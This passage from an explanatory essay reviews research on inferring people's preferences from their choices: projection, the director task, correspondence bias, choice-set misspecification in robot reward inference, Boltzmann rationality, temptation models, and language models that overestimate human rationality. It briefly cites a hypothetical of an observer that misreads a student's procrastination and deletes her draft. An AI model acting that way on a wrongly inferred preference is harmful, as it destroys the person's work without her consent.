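of preferring it too. An agent who likes the aisle and has asked nobody else has $s = 1$ and $n = 1$, so the right estimate is 2/3. For an agent who likes the window it is 1/3. The two agents differ by 33 percentage points and neither is biased.

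Now each agent looks up ten randomly chosen clients and finds that three of them prefer the aisle. Counting their own preference as an eleventh, the aisle-lover should estimate 5/13, or 38%, and the window-lover 4/13, or 31%. The justified difference is now only eight points. An aisle-lover who still says two-thirds is giving their own taste far more weight than anyone else's. In 1994, Krueger and Clement called this excess the "truly false consensus effect" and judged it impossible to eliminate.

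The same reasoning gives a prior for an individual client. An agent who values time over money, and knows nothing else, can reasonably assign a probability of 2/3 to a new client having the same preference. If the client then books three cheap flights, with $\beta$ at 1 as before, the probability that the client values money rises to 0.91. If the agent had started out 95% sure that the client preferred time, the same three bookings would raise that probability to only 0.51. Mild projection saves the work of building a prior and is soon corrected by evidence, but strong projection can persist despite most of the evidence an agent will ever get.

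Dawes's argument also requires the observer to be typical of the group. A travel agent who flies on staff discounts isn't typical, at least when it comes to prices. The students who were told which cola was which before tasting them weren't typical either. The difference seemed obvious to them because of information the other tasters lacked, so their impression was poor evidence of what those tasters would notice.

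A person's current situation can also make them atypical. According to the review *It's Not You, It's Me*, people project their opinions, their valuations of objects and even their thirst onto others. Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein (2001), in *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange*, studied buyers and sellers. People value a thing more once they own it, and non-owners underestimate how much more. Buyers therefore offer too little and can easily mistake an owner's refusal for greed. Van Boven et al. suggest that people make such judgments by first estimating how they would feel in the other person's situation, then adjusting for differences between themselves and that person. A buyer can misjudge how they would feel as the owner even if the seller is exactly like them.

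People are less likely to project when they think their own view is irrelevant. Epley and colleagues give the example of loggers and environmentalists, who probably judge each other by what they already believe about the other side's ideology. People in such disputes tend to exaggerate how much they differ from their opponents, which is the opposite of the error that projection causes. An observer who doesn't project needs another basis for judgment, and a stereotype is often the easiest one to use.

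### Following another person's instructions

Much of the evidence on how hard it is to correct for another person's view comes from the *director task*. A participant and a "director" sit on opposite sides of a grid of shelves, and the director asks the participant to move objects. Some compartments are closed on the director's side, so the director can't see what is in them. In an example that Rubio Fernandez (2017) describes, the director asks for the small candle. The participant can see three candles, but the smallest is hidden from the director, so the director must mean the medium-sized one. Participants often look at the smallest candle first, and sometimes reach for it.

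In *Reflexively mindblind*, Lin, Keysar and Epley (2010) tested whether avoiding this error depends on mental resources. In one experiment, people with a smaller working memory were worse at using what the speaker knew to interpret instructions. In the other, a second task that competed for people's attention also made them more self-centred. People used their own knowledge automatically but needed effort to use the speaker's. *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?* also cites a study in which time pressure kept speakers from allowing for what their listeners could see, and another in which demands on memory led 8- and 10-year-olds to make more self-centred errors.

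Reminding people of the difference seems to help little. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* describes an earlier experiment by Keysar and colleagues in which participants put the confusing object into an opaque bag themselves, and even swapped roles with the director for practice. They still made as many errors as before, whether the director didn't know what was in the bag or had a false belief about it. So participants probably knew that the director couldn't see the object but failed to use that knowledge when they heard the instruction. The bias also isn't limited to Western participants. In *Perspective-taking across cultures*, Taiwanese adults were as self-centred as British ones, although earlier studies had found no such errors in behaviour among participants from a similar background.

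Researchers dispute what these errors measure. *Error rate on the director's task* reports that people make about as many errors when they have to work out what a photograph taken from the far side of the shelves would show. A camera has no beliefs, so the difficulty may lie in picturing the shelves from another angle. Other researchers blame the need to ignore a distracting object, and Samuel et al. (2020) question whether a self-centred error requires another person's perspective at all. If they are right, the task is a weaker test of how people infer what others think than its users hoped. A travel agent who has to set aside something they know about flights faces a similar demand on attention, but doesn't have to picture anything from another angle.

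### Sharing the effort

A listener who neglects the speaker's view may be relying on the speaker to be clear. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2021), in *The division of labor in communication*, turned this idea into a model. Each partner chooses a weight $w$ between 0, which means using only their own view, and 1, which means fully considering the other's. The best weight maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy} \mid w] - \kappa w$$

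where $\kappa$ is the cost of perspective-taking. (Hawkins and colleagues write $\beta$ for this cost, which has nothing to do with the $\beta$ of Boltzmann rationality.) How much accuracy a listener gains from a higher $w$ depends on how carefully the speaker chooses words, and the other way round. If perspective-taking is free, both should use a weight of 1. With $\kappa$ at 0.1, the best weights in their simulation were 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener. They chose that cost for illustration, so the calculation shows that half-hearted perspective-taking can be optimal and leaves open whether people get the amount right.

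An online experiment tested whether speakers do their share of perspective-taking by having 83 pairs of people play a simple version of the director task. The speaker typed a description of one object in a grid, such as a star. When curtains hid part of the grid from the speaker but not from the listener, speakers used 1.25 more words on average, even though "star" was enough to pick out the object among those they could see. Adding a second visible star increased descriptions by only 0.56 words. Speakers evidently considered that the listener might see another star behind a curtain. They gave the listener's perspective almost full weight (an estimated value near 1), perhaps because the game was too easy for effort to matter.

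A second experiment reused the harder objects from the study by Keysar and colleagues, in which an assistant played the director and read from a script. The script was deliberately ambiguous. For instance, the director would ask for "the tape" when the listener could see both a cassette and a roll of sticky tape. Hawkins and colleagues gave some of their 116 pairs the script and let the others use their own words. Listeners went for the hidden object on 51% of the critical trials with the script, compared with 20% with free descriptions.

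So much of the self-centredness in the older experiments seems to have come from listeners who expected normal cooperation and didn't get it. Errors also fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. Hawkins and colleagues infer that listeners learned to put in more effort when their partner put in less, though ordinary practice could produce the same drop. Even with cooperative speakers, listeners made errors on a fifth of the critical trials. Three of the eight object sets accounted for most of those errors, and the worst involved two brushes so similar that almost no extra detail would have told them apart.

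An observer who gets information directly from the person can use this division of labour. A client who writes "cheap, but I have to be home by bedtime" has anticipated what the agent doesn't know and supplied it. But clients only fill gaps they are aware of. A client who thinks the agent remembers the children from last year may just write "cheap". An agent who studies old bookings gets no such help, because the client didn't make those bookings to explain anything.

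### Starting simple and switching when surprised

An observer can also project at first and drop the assumption when the person's behaviour contradicts it. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, tested this on people walking through mazes on a computer screen. They recruited 122 participants, who had to find their way out of up to six mazes each, and collected 687 complete paths. Each maze had four possible exits of different colours. The researchers varied what the walkers knew:

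- With *no uncertainty*, walkers saw the whole maze and the one exit they had to reach.
- With *destination uncertainty*, they saw the maze and all four exits but not the colours, and had to find, say, the red one. A colour appeared only when the exit came into their line of sight.
- With *path uncertainty*, they saw their exit but only the three squares of maze nearest to them in any direction.

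These differences affected how directly people walked. With no uncertainty, over 83% of paths were at most a fifth longer than the shortest route. That share was about 32% with path uncertainty and under 8% with destination uncertainty, since most people had to try several exits.

The observer in this study is a program that knows the maze and the colours and tries to predict each of the walker's steps. Its *complete model* considers four exits the walker might want, 24 ways the walker might think the colours are arranged, and two states of knowledge about the walls (the walker either knows the maze or assumes that every unseen square is open). These 192 combinations are already a drastic simplification, because a grid of 13 by 20 squares allows about $1.85 \times 10^{78}$ arrangements of walls. All the models use Boltzmann rationality with $\beta$ set to 1.5.

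Three simpler models make different assumptions about the walker. The first, pure projection, assumes that the walker has all the information the program has, so the program has to infer only which exit the walker wants. The second assumes that the walker knows the maze but may not know the colours. The third assumes that the walker knows where the exits are and treats unseen squares as open.

The *switching* strategy starts with pure projection and keeps a running total of surprise. A step to which the current model gave probability $P$ adds $-\log P$ to the total, so a step with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 and one with a probability of 0.05 adds 3. When the total passes 20, which takes seven steps with a probability of 0.05 or 29 with a probability of 0.5, the program checks which of the three simple models best explains the whole path so far and continues with that one. It then raises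 the threshold by half to avoid reconsidering too often.

The table gives the average total surprise per path, which measures how badly each model predicted, and the average computing time.

| Model | All paths | No uncertainty | Destination uncertainty | Path uncertainty | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 43.7 | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 33.2 |
| Walker knows everything | 47.8 | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 1.2 |
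| Walker knows the maze | 49.0 | 33.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 1.5 |
| Walker knows the exits | 45.6 | 22.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 1.4 |
| Switching | 34.2 | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 2.6 |

When walkers knew where their exit was, projection had less than half the error of the complete model and took a small fraction of the time. When they didn't know, its error jumped to 75.4, because the program still predicted that they would head straight for the exit. Over all paths, the complete model beat every simple model that stuck to a single assumption. Only switching between assumptions did better, matching or beating the complete model on 85% of the paths.

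Pöppel and Kopp explain that the complete model predicted worse, even though it considers more possibilities, because it could rule out so few of them that it gave almost every step about the same probability. For example, suppose four corridors meet at a crossroads and each has an exit at the end. A walker is a few steps into the north corridor and can go on or turn back. Someone who wants the north exit goes on with probability 0.95. By now, pure projection gives the north exit a probability near 1, so each further step adds only 0.05 to its error. The complete model still treats all four exits as equally likely destinations, so it gives going on a probability of 0.27, and each further step adds 1.3 to its error.

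The complete model does poorly partly because it keeps separate probabilities for the colour the walker wants and for where the walker thinks the colours are, and it revises the second set only when an exit comes into view. Until then, it treats a step north as equally likely whichever colour the walker wants, so the step changes neither set. A model that tracked each combination of wanted colour and believed layout would have inferred that the walker was heading north, even without identifying which colour the walker expected there. The result therefore illustrates the risk of spreading probability over too many possibilities, but it is weaker evidence that simple models beat complete ones in general.

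The scoring also favors switching. According to Pöppel and Kopp, switching gets the same score as a simple model whenever it ends up using that model, so its score must apply the final choice to the whole path, including early steps it had predicted differently at the time. Someone who knew each walker's condition beforehand and always used the matching simple model would have had an average error of about 35.6, so 34.2 is suspiciously good for a program that had to work out the condition along the way. The difference in speed is more reliable, although some of it probably comes from the programming, because the program can store and reuse distances through a known maze, while distances through a half-seen one change with every new square.

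When an observer infers values, surprise may not reveal that it has wrongly assumed someone shares its knowledge, because a wrong value often explains everything the person does. The mistake is easier to detect in a maze, where a walker who doesn't know where the exit is soon does something that no choice of exit can explain. Suppose instead that a client flies to Vienna every month. The agent knows about the night train, assumes that the client does too, and concludes that the client dislikes trains. That conclusion predicts each booking, so surprise never builds up and the agent has no reason to wonder whether the client has heard of the night train.

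## Reading a choice without its circumstances

A client books a 6 a.m. flight, and the travel agent concludes that she likes early starts. She might, or her manager may have called a meeting for nine, or the later flights may have sold out. To allow for these possibilities, the agent would have to work out how attractive each available flight would be under every candidate reward function. Even with ten flights and four candidates, that means calculating forty values. The agent avoids this by treating the booking as a direct sign of what the client wants, in effect dropping the situation, $s$, from the likelihood $P(a \mid R, s)$.

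The situation includes both the pressures on the client and the options open to her. An agent who ignores either can misread her.

### Busy observers

People who see someone act under pressure still tend to infer an attitude or character that matches the action. Psychologists call this the *correspondence bias*, or the fundamental attribution error. In Jones and Harris's classic 1967 experiment, students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even students who knew an instructor had assigned the position thought the author leaned towards it.

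In *On Cognitive Busyness*, Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) proposed that an observer first recognises what a person is doing, then infers a trait from it, and finally corrects that inference for the situation. They argued that the first two steps are nearly automatic but correction takes effort, so they expected that busy observers would tend to skip it.

To test this, they showed 47 students seven short, silent clips of a woman talking to a stranger. In five of the clips she looked very nervous. Subtitles gave the topic of each conversation. For those five clips, some students saw topics that would make most people nervous, such as sexual fantasies or public humiliation, while the others saw harmless topics, such as world travel or great books. Half the students also had to memorise the topics in order. Everyone then rated how anxious the woman was in daily life, on a 13-point scale.

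| Topics in the nervous clips | Only watching | Also memorising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Embarrassing | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Students who only watched took the topics into account, but busy students hardly did, even though they remembered the topics better, scoring 11.8 out of 14 on a memory test compared with 10.3. Compared with the other students, busy students thought the woman was more anxious when the topics explained her nervousness and less anxious when nothing did.

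In a second experiment, students heard a man read a speech for or against legal abortion, knowing that he hadn't chosen his side. Some expected to write and read out an assigned speech themselves afterwards. On a 13-point scale of support for legal abortion, students who only had to listen rated the speakers for and against 3.3 points apart. Those who had their own speech to worry about rated them 6.4 points apart, even though they would soon be in the speaker's position. This experiment comes closer to moral values than most because it concerned an attitude to abortion.

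Both experiments were small. The key result of the first only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the second was left with 47 students after the researchers excluded 16 who doubted the set-up. Gilbert and colleagues caution that a shortage of mental resources fits their results but is not the only possible explanation. They also describe the correspondence bias in undistracted observers as reliable but very small.

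Later evidence is stronger for the bias itself than for the effect of being busy. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 published findings with a total of 15,305 participants, and about half held up. The correspondence bias was among those that did, according to FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. That replication did not test busyness, but Weary, Vaughn and colleagues (2006) tested it in *Adjusting for the correspondence bias* and found a compatible result. People who often doubt their understanding of social behaviour corrected more for the situation, but only when they had enough attention to spare.

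Differences between people in how much they ignore circumstances are harder to explain by limited capacity. *Correspondence Bias* presents a scale of how much people neglect external demands and reports that this tendency is distinct from intelligence and cognitive reflection. The same person could still neglect those demands more when busy.

### When the inference is rational

Walker, Smith and Vul (2015) argue in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world* that the readers of the Castro essays made no mistake. Calling the readers' inference an error assumes that an instruction fully determines what people write, but in a 1980 study the paper cites, fewer than 70% of students complied when asked to write in support of a controversial school policy. Someone who complies is therefore at least a little more likely to agree with the assigned position than someone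 who refuses.

In their model, a person's disposition $d$ and the pressure of the situation $s$ add up to determine the probability of an act:

$$P(\text{act}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s+d)}}$$

Suppose an author is equally likely to be a mild supporter of Castro ($d = 1$) or a mild opponent ($d = -1$). If the author can choose freely ($s = 0$), a supporter writes a favourable essay with probability 0.73 and an opponent with probability 0.27. A reader who sees a favourable essay should put the probability that the author is a supporter at 0.73. Now suppose an instructor asks for a favourable essay, with enough pressure ($s = 2$) to persuade 88% of people with no opinion. A supporter complies with probability 0.95 and an opponent with probability 0.73, so the reader's estimate should fall to 0.57. It returns to 0.50 only when the pressure is close to irresistible.

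The model also explains a finding that doesn't fit the usual account of the bias, in which people overrate character and underrate situations. In a 1982 experiment by Quattrone, people read an essay about legalising marijuana and learned that the author already held the view it expressed. They still inferred that the experimenters had pushed the author in that direction. The model predicts this inference as well as the more familiar one, where people infer an attitude despite knowing about the pressure, because neither an attitude nor a situation fully determines what someone writes.

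This is a good defence of readers who draw some conclusion from an assigned essay, but it doesn't explain why busy observers draw a stronger one. Gilbert's busy and undistracted listeners both knew that the speaker had no choice. If they also agreed on how strong the pressure was, the same evidence should have led them to the same conclusion, so a gap of 3.3 points and a gap of 6.4 can't both be right. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) treat the busyness studies as outside the scope of their longer paper, *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*. Both accounts may be partly true, in that some inference from constrained behaviour is justified but busy people infer too much.

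To separate them, researchers need to know how strong observers think the pressure is. Walker and colleagues had to choose plausible values because the original experimenters never asked. They acknowledge that a model could fit the same data by assuming that people underestimate the pressure of situations, which would restate the supposed error in Bayesian terms. According to Walker and colleagues' 2022 paper, Morris and Larrick did ask when they repeated the Castro study in 1995. On average, participants expected 85% of people to comply, and their judgments of the author were consistent with their own estimates. In a 2021 study by Walker and Vul, one group estimated how many people could toss a coin into various containers, and those estimates predicted how another group judged a player's skill. This supports the model, although the study tested judgments of skill rather than of attitudes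 or desires.

A more decisive experiment would keep some observers busy and ask everyone how many people would comply. If busy observers gave the same estimate as the others but inferred a stronger attitude, they would have failed to correct for the pressure to comply. If they gave a lower estimate, their reasoning could be sound and their view of the situation wrong. Researchers could also make the pressure almost irresistible. A rational observer should then infer nothing about the author's attitude, while one who skips the correction would still infer an attitude. Comparing the estimates with the actual compliance rate would show whether observers who reason consistently also get the right answer.

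### The same choice from two options and from five

The available options matter even when nobody applies pressure. Suppose a client books with an airline, Northern. The agent's two hypotheses are that she values Northern two units above any other airline and that she has no preference. The agent gives the first a prior probability of one-third and sets $\beta$ to 1.

| Airlines on offer | Books Northern if she prefers it | Books Northern if she has no preference | Probability that she prefers it |
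|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

If she booked Northern when only two airlines were on offer, she still more likely has no preference, but if there were five, she more likely prefers Northern. Someone who didn't care would probably have booked one of the other four.

An agent who gets the number of options wrong can confidently infer a preference that doesn't exist. Suppose the client has no preference and sees only Northern and one rival. Over 20 trips she books each of them ten times. An agent who knows she had two options will become almost certain that she has no preference. But if the agent thinks she had five airlines to choose from, each Northern booking multiplies the odds that she prefers it by 3.24, and each booking with the rival multiplies them by 0.44. After 20 trips the agent is 94% sure that she prefers Northern.

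### What people infer from a set of options

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether people use the options in this way. They gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing the bags of candy someone could have taken and the bag they took, which always contained a particular candy, X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X. Taking X alone when the other options were single pieces of four other candies ranked highest. Taking a bag with X and three other candies over a bag with one candy ranked low, since almost anyone would take the fuller bag. For about half the students, the cards showed electric shocks instead of candies, and the question was how well the person tolerated shock X.

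The researchers compared these rankings with those of an inverse decision-making model, which adds up the value of the items in each bag, assumes Boltzmann rationality and applies Bayes' rule. The rank correlation between the model's and the students' rankings was 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks, where 1 would mean identical orders. The researchers did not fit the model to the students' answers.

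They also tried using only part of the calculation. One version included how likely the choice would be if the person liked X best, but left out how likely it would be otherwise. Its results correlated negatively with the students' rankings, at −0.51 for candies and −0.28 for shocks. For example, someone offered only one bag is certain to take it whatever they like, so this version counts the choice as excellent evidence of their preference. The travel agent makes the same mistake by reasoning that someone who loves early starts would certainly have booked the 6 a.m. flight, ignoring that it was the only one left.

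A person could also use less effort by counting cues, such as how many items the chooser took, how many they gave up and whether X was in every bag. Jern and colleagues listed ten cues and fitted weights to them. All ten together couldn't match the inverse decision-making model for candies, but two were enough to beat it for shocks. When the researchers fitted the weights on some cards and tested them on others, however, the average correlation was only 0.77 for candies and 0.69 for shocks, compared with 0.98 and 0.90 for the inverse model. A version that penalised large weights did better, at 0.85 and 0.88, nearly matching the inverse model for shocks.

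For 21 of the 39 students in the shock group whose rankings the researchers analysed, a single cue matched the rankings better than the full model did, though the cue varied between students. People may therefore reason about options fairly thoroughly when choices are pleasant and rely on simple cues when choices are unpleasant.

Another weakness of cue-counting is that cues can conflict. Suppose Lee takes a bag with X and A, leaving two other bags of two candies each. Rachel takes a bag with only X, leaving two bags of one candy each. Rachel took fewer other candies along with X, which suggests that she likes X more, but Lee gave up more candies, which suggests that he does. The psychologist Darren Newtson found in 1974 that people judge the person in Rachel's position to have the stronger preference, but his two rules gave no way to decide between the cues. The inverse model slightly favours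 Rachel, and so did participants when Jern and colleagues repeated the comparison in a second experiment.

Their third experiment tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. Thirty participants compared eight pairs of choices. In one kind of pair, one person had picked X over A once and another had done so several times. If people always took what they liked best, the repeated choices would add no evidence. But participants saw them as stronger evidence, and in all eight pairs they leaned in the direction Boltzmann rationality predicts. They apparently allow for some randomness or for reasons they can't see, at least with candy. Jern and colleagues doubt that anyone would expect a person to hesitate between $10 and $20.

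These results concern simple preferences, and participants could see every option. They show that people can take options into account, but not whether people still do so when they are busy or have to work out what the options were.

The model also treats every option as distinct, even when two are identical. If a commuter drives instead of taking a red bus, adding an identical blue bus makes the model infer a stronger liking for driving. The same error can occur in flight searches, because airlines often sell seats on one plane under several names. If the four alternatives to Northern are all the same flight, the client has only two options, and the agent should use the first row of the table.

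### Robots that assume the wrong options

To learn from a person's choice, a robot has to assume which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer a taste for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Assuming the wrong set of options is called *choice-set misspecification*. It often starts with projection, as when the robot sees both packs and assumes the shopper did too.

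If the person picks something that isn't on the robot's list of possible choices, the robot can detect that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on some safe behaviour. They studied the cases where the person's choice doesn't reveal the error.

The travel agent example shows how these cases differ. Suppose a client books a $500 flight. She wants either to save money or to have comfort, which rises with price. Each $100 saved is worth one unit to her if she wants to save money, and each $100 of extra comfort is worth one unit if she wants comfort. The two goals are equally likely beforehand, and $\beta$ is 1. The last two columns give the probability that she wants to save money.

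| Client's real options | Agent's assumed options | Correct inference | Agent's inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500, $600 | $500, $600, $700 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| $500, $600, $700 | $500, $600 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| $500, $600 | $400, $500, $600 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| $500, $600 | $400, $500 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

In the first two rows, the agent is somewhat too sure or not sure enough but still gets the client's preference right. The two rows are mirror images, so the mistakes cancel out on average if they are equally common. Freedman and colleagues prove more generally that if a person would make the same choice from either set, and the robot is as likely to confuse the sets one way as the other, the expected loss from the confusion is zero, though any single mistake can still do damage.

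The third row is like the peanuts example. The agent thinks the client turned down a better deal, which she never saw, and learns nothing from the booking. In the last row, the agent draws the opposite of the right conclusion. The client took the cheaper of her two flights, but it is the more expensive of the two on the agent's list, so a thrifty client looks like one who pays for comfort. This can happen when the agent's list includes a better option that the client didn't have and omits the worse ones she rejected.

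Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in simulations. A simulated person showed a robot the best available path across a grid with patches of lava, and the robot inferred how much the person minded lava and long walks. The researchers then calculated *regret*, the reward that the robot lost by assuming the wrong set of paths instead of the right one. They tested 24 cases of each kind:

- When the best path was in both sets, average regret was close to zero, between −0.04 and 0.04.
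- When the robot's set contained all the person's paths plus a better one, average regret was 0.23.
- When the robot's set contained a better path but lacked some of the person's, average regret was 2.06, and the worst case reached 24.7.

Most wrong assumptions did no harm (the median was zero for every kind of mistake), but a few did a great deal. In the worst cases, the person's path was the longest on the robot's list and crossed the most lava, and the robot concluded that the person liked long paths and lava.

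The researchers drew most of these sets at random, but people don't overlook options at random. They also tested one realistic bias, in which a person might take the word "goal" to mean the place where a path must end, and so consider only paths that finish there. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Including this one extra path led to a regret of 0.67.

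Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large set of options, because a larger set is more likely to include the bad ones that the person rejected. That protects against reversals, but the robot has to evaluate every added option under every candidate reward function, and a long list will often include things the person never noticed, like the cheap peanuts. The reassuring results also assume that the person always picks the best available option. The client with no preference between airlines didn't, and an agent who assumed too many options inferred a preference she didn't have. Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot could check its list with the person. The travel agent could ask the client which flights came up in her search, since her bookings alone don't show that.

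## Assuming that people choose almost rationally

Even if the travel agent knows exactly which flights the client saw and what pressures she was under, the agent still has to know how she chooses between them. She might compare every fare, take the first tolerable one, or always underestimate how tired an early start will make her. Most observers skip this question and assume that everyone usually picks the best option and otherwise slips at random, which is called Boltzmann rationality. They often use the same $\beta$ for everybody.

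### What the formula saves

Boltzmann rationality sums up a person's whole way of choosing in one number. For a simple choice between two options, the observer doesn't even have to search through candidate reward functions. If someone picks A over B with probability $p$, the difference in value follows directly:

$$Q(A) - Q(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Economists and computer scientists arrived at this choice model separately, according to Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the computer scientists' name for learning a reward function from behaviour. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of the recommended routes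 by 16 to 24%.

Economists and AI researchers often interpret the randomness differently. In the economists' version, people always choose what is best for them, but their choices look random because the observer can't see all their reasons. In much of the work on AI, the randomness stands for mistakes. The probabilities are the same either way, but the interpretation affects how an assistant should respond. When a client picks the apparently worse of two pension plans 30% of the time, the assistant should help her if she is making mistakes, but respect her choice if she has a reason it can't see, such as an objection to what the other plan invests in.

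### A healthy meal and a better pension

Using one $\beta$ for every choice causes errors when some choices are harder than others. Suppose someone picks the healthier of two lunches 90% of the time. This choice is easy because both dishes are on the counter, and the person's true $\beta$ is 2. They pick the better of two pension plans only 70% of the time, because the plans differ in fees and tax rules that few people understand, and the person's true $\beta$ for this choice is 0.5. An observer assumes a $\beta$ of 1 for both.

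| | Healthier lunch | Better pension |
|---|---|---|
| How often the person picks it | 90% | 70% |
| $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| True $\beta$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| True difference in value | 1.10 | 1.69 |
| Difference the observer infers | 2.20 | 0.85 |

The person cares more about the pension, but the observer concludes that they care more about lunch. An assistant that relied on this conclusion to choose a job for them would pick one with a healthier canteen over one with a better pension.

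Watching another 10,000 lunches would measure the 90% more precisely but wouldn't correct the error. Changing $\beta$ wouldn't correct it either, as long as it is the same for both choices, because the inferred value of the lunch would still be 2.6 times that of the pension. The formula reproduces both percentages exactly, so the observer can't detect the error from a poor fit. An observer who uses a single $\beta$ mistakes difficulty for indifference, and so undervalues whatever people find hard to choose well, which probably includes insurance and medical treatment as well as pensions.

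To correct this, the observer needs a separate measurement of $\beta$ for each kind of choice. Suppose two pension plans are identical except that one is worth 2 units more. If the person picks the better one 73% of the time, then $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, which gives the right answer of 1.69 for the original choice. But each test choice has to be as confusing as the real one.

The formula is also an odd model of limited thinkers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who fits it perfectly would have to know the exact value of every option. Such a person would make mistakes only when choosing, whereas real people often misjudge the values themselves and tend to do so in the same way each time.

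### Temptation and false beliefs

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. People regularly underestimate how long tasks take, so the student probably wanted to finish earlier. An observer who treats every mistake as random noise has no reason to prefer that explanation to the opposite one, in which the student overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later.

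To avoid such mistakes, an observer can put specific biases into the choice model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for temptation. They model temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies the value of something $d$ steps away by

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so people can change their minds as a reward gets closer. Many would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet would wait 31 days for $110 rather than take $100 after 30.

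Suppose Alice is walking to a vegetarian café that is five steps away and worth 10 to her. She will pass a donut store, worth 6, after three steps. With $k = 1$, the café's discounted value at the start is $10/6 \approx 1.67$ and the donut store's is $6/4 = 1.5$, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the donut store, it is worth 6, while the café, now two steps away, has a discounted value of only $10/3 \approx 3.3$, so she goes into the donut store.

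Evans and colleagues call Alice *naive* because she didn't foresee this. Beth, a *sophisticated* planner with the same tastes, knows what would happen at the door and takes a longer route that avoids the store. A standard observer has trouble explaining either route. If Alice wanted a donut, she could have gone to a nearer donut store, and if Beth simply wanted the café, she could have taken a shorter route.

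The program built by Evans and colleagues considers preferences, beliefs, impatience, type of planner and amount of random noise together. From Alice's walk, it infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is a naive planner who prefers the café to donuts, but not by enough to resist the donuts. This takes extra computation. An observer who allows ten noise levels, ten strengths of discounting and both types of planner must test 200 combinations for every candidate set of preferences, even before considering false beliefs.

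Evans and colleagues then checked whether people reason similarly. In the most telling of their three experiments, 50 participants saw the same character make three trips. Two ended at a donut store, and on the third the character took a longer route to the café. A model without temptation counts the visits, infers a preference for donuts and treats the café trip as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought so too. With 50 people the margin of error is about 14 percentage points (the paper gives 7), so participants may have been evenly split, but many of them clearly did more than count visits.

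The other two experiments tested how people explain a single walk like Alice's or Beth's. In one, 120 participants saw earlier trips that suggested the character liked the café, then rated a list of explanations. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible. In the other, 71 participants knew nothing about the character's tastes and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned a false belief, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop was open, or a simple preference more often than temptation. People may therefore think of temptation mainly when they already know what someone would rather do.

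These results show that the program's inferences match those of human observers, who can be wrong. The characters were invented, so they had no true preferences to check the inferences against, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority. A detailed choice model can also do harm if it contains the wrong bias. Shah and colleagues imagine an observer who attributes the late paper to hyperbolic discounting. The observer might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

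### Language models that expect rational people

In the candy experiment by Jern and colleagues, people interpreted choices much as a model based on Boltzmann rationality does. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models also assume that people choose almost rationally, and whether this assumption helps the models predict what people do.

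The predictions covered 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, each made by at least 15 people. A player who wants the most money on average takes the gamble with the higher *expected value*, the sum of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. People's choices correlated with this rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule and only 0.61 with people's actual choices.

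Four other models showed the same tendency, and it was stronger in more capable ones. The predictions of the smallest, Llama-3-8B, had a correlation of 0.57 with expected value. When the models answered without reasoning first, their predictions were much less rational but mostly no more accurate. Without reasoning first, GPT-4-Turbo seemed not to use the probabilities at all in some cases. When the researchers had GPT-4o predict the choices of monkeys, it predicted less rational behaviour, which was closer to what people had done.

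Some of the apparent overconfidence could be sensible, because a predictor who wants to be right as often as possible should always predict the more popular gamble, even if 40% of people choose the other one. But Liu and colleagues also asked what percentage of people would take each gamble, and those predictions were only slightly less tied to expected value.

The models then did the candy task, judging which of two choices was better evidence that someone liked a particular candy. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. For electric shocks, where people depart further from the rational model, the correlation was 0.87. GPT-4o therefore interpreted choices much as people do, although it was poor at predicting them, and an engineer who checked GPT-4o only against human judgments would find almost nothing wrong.

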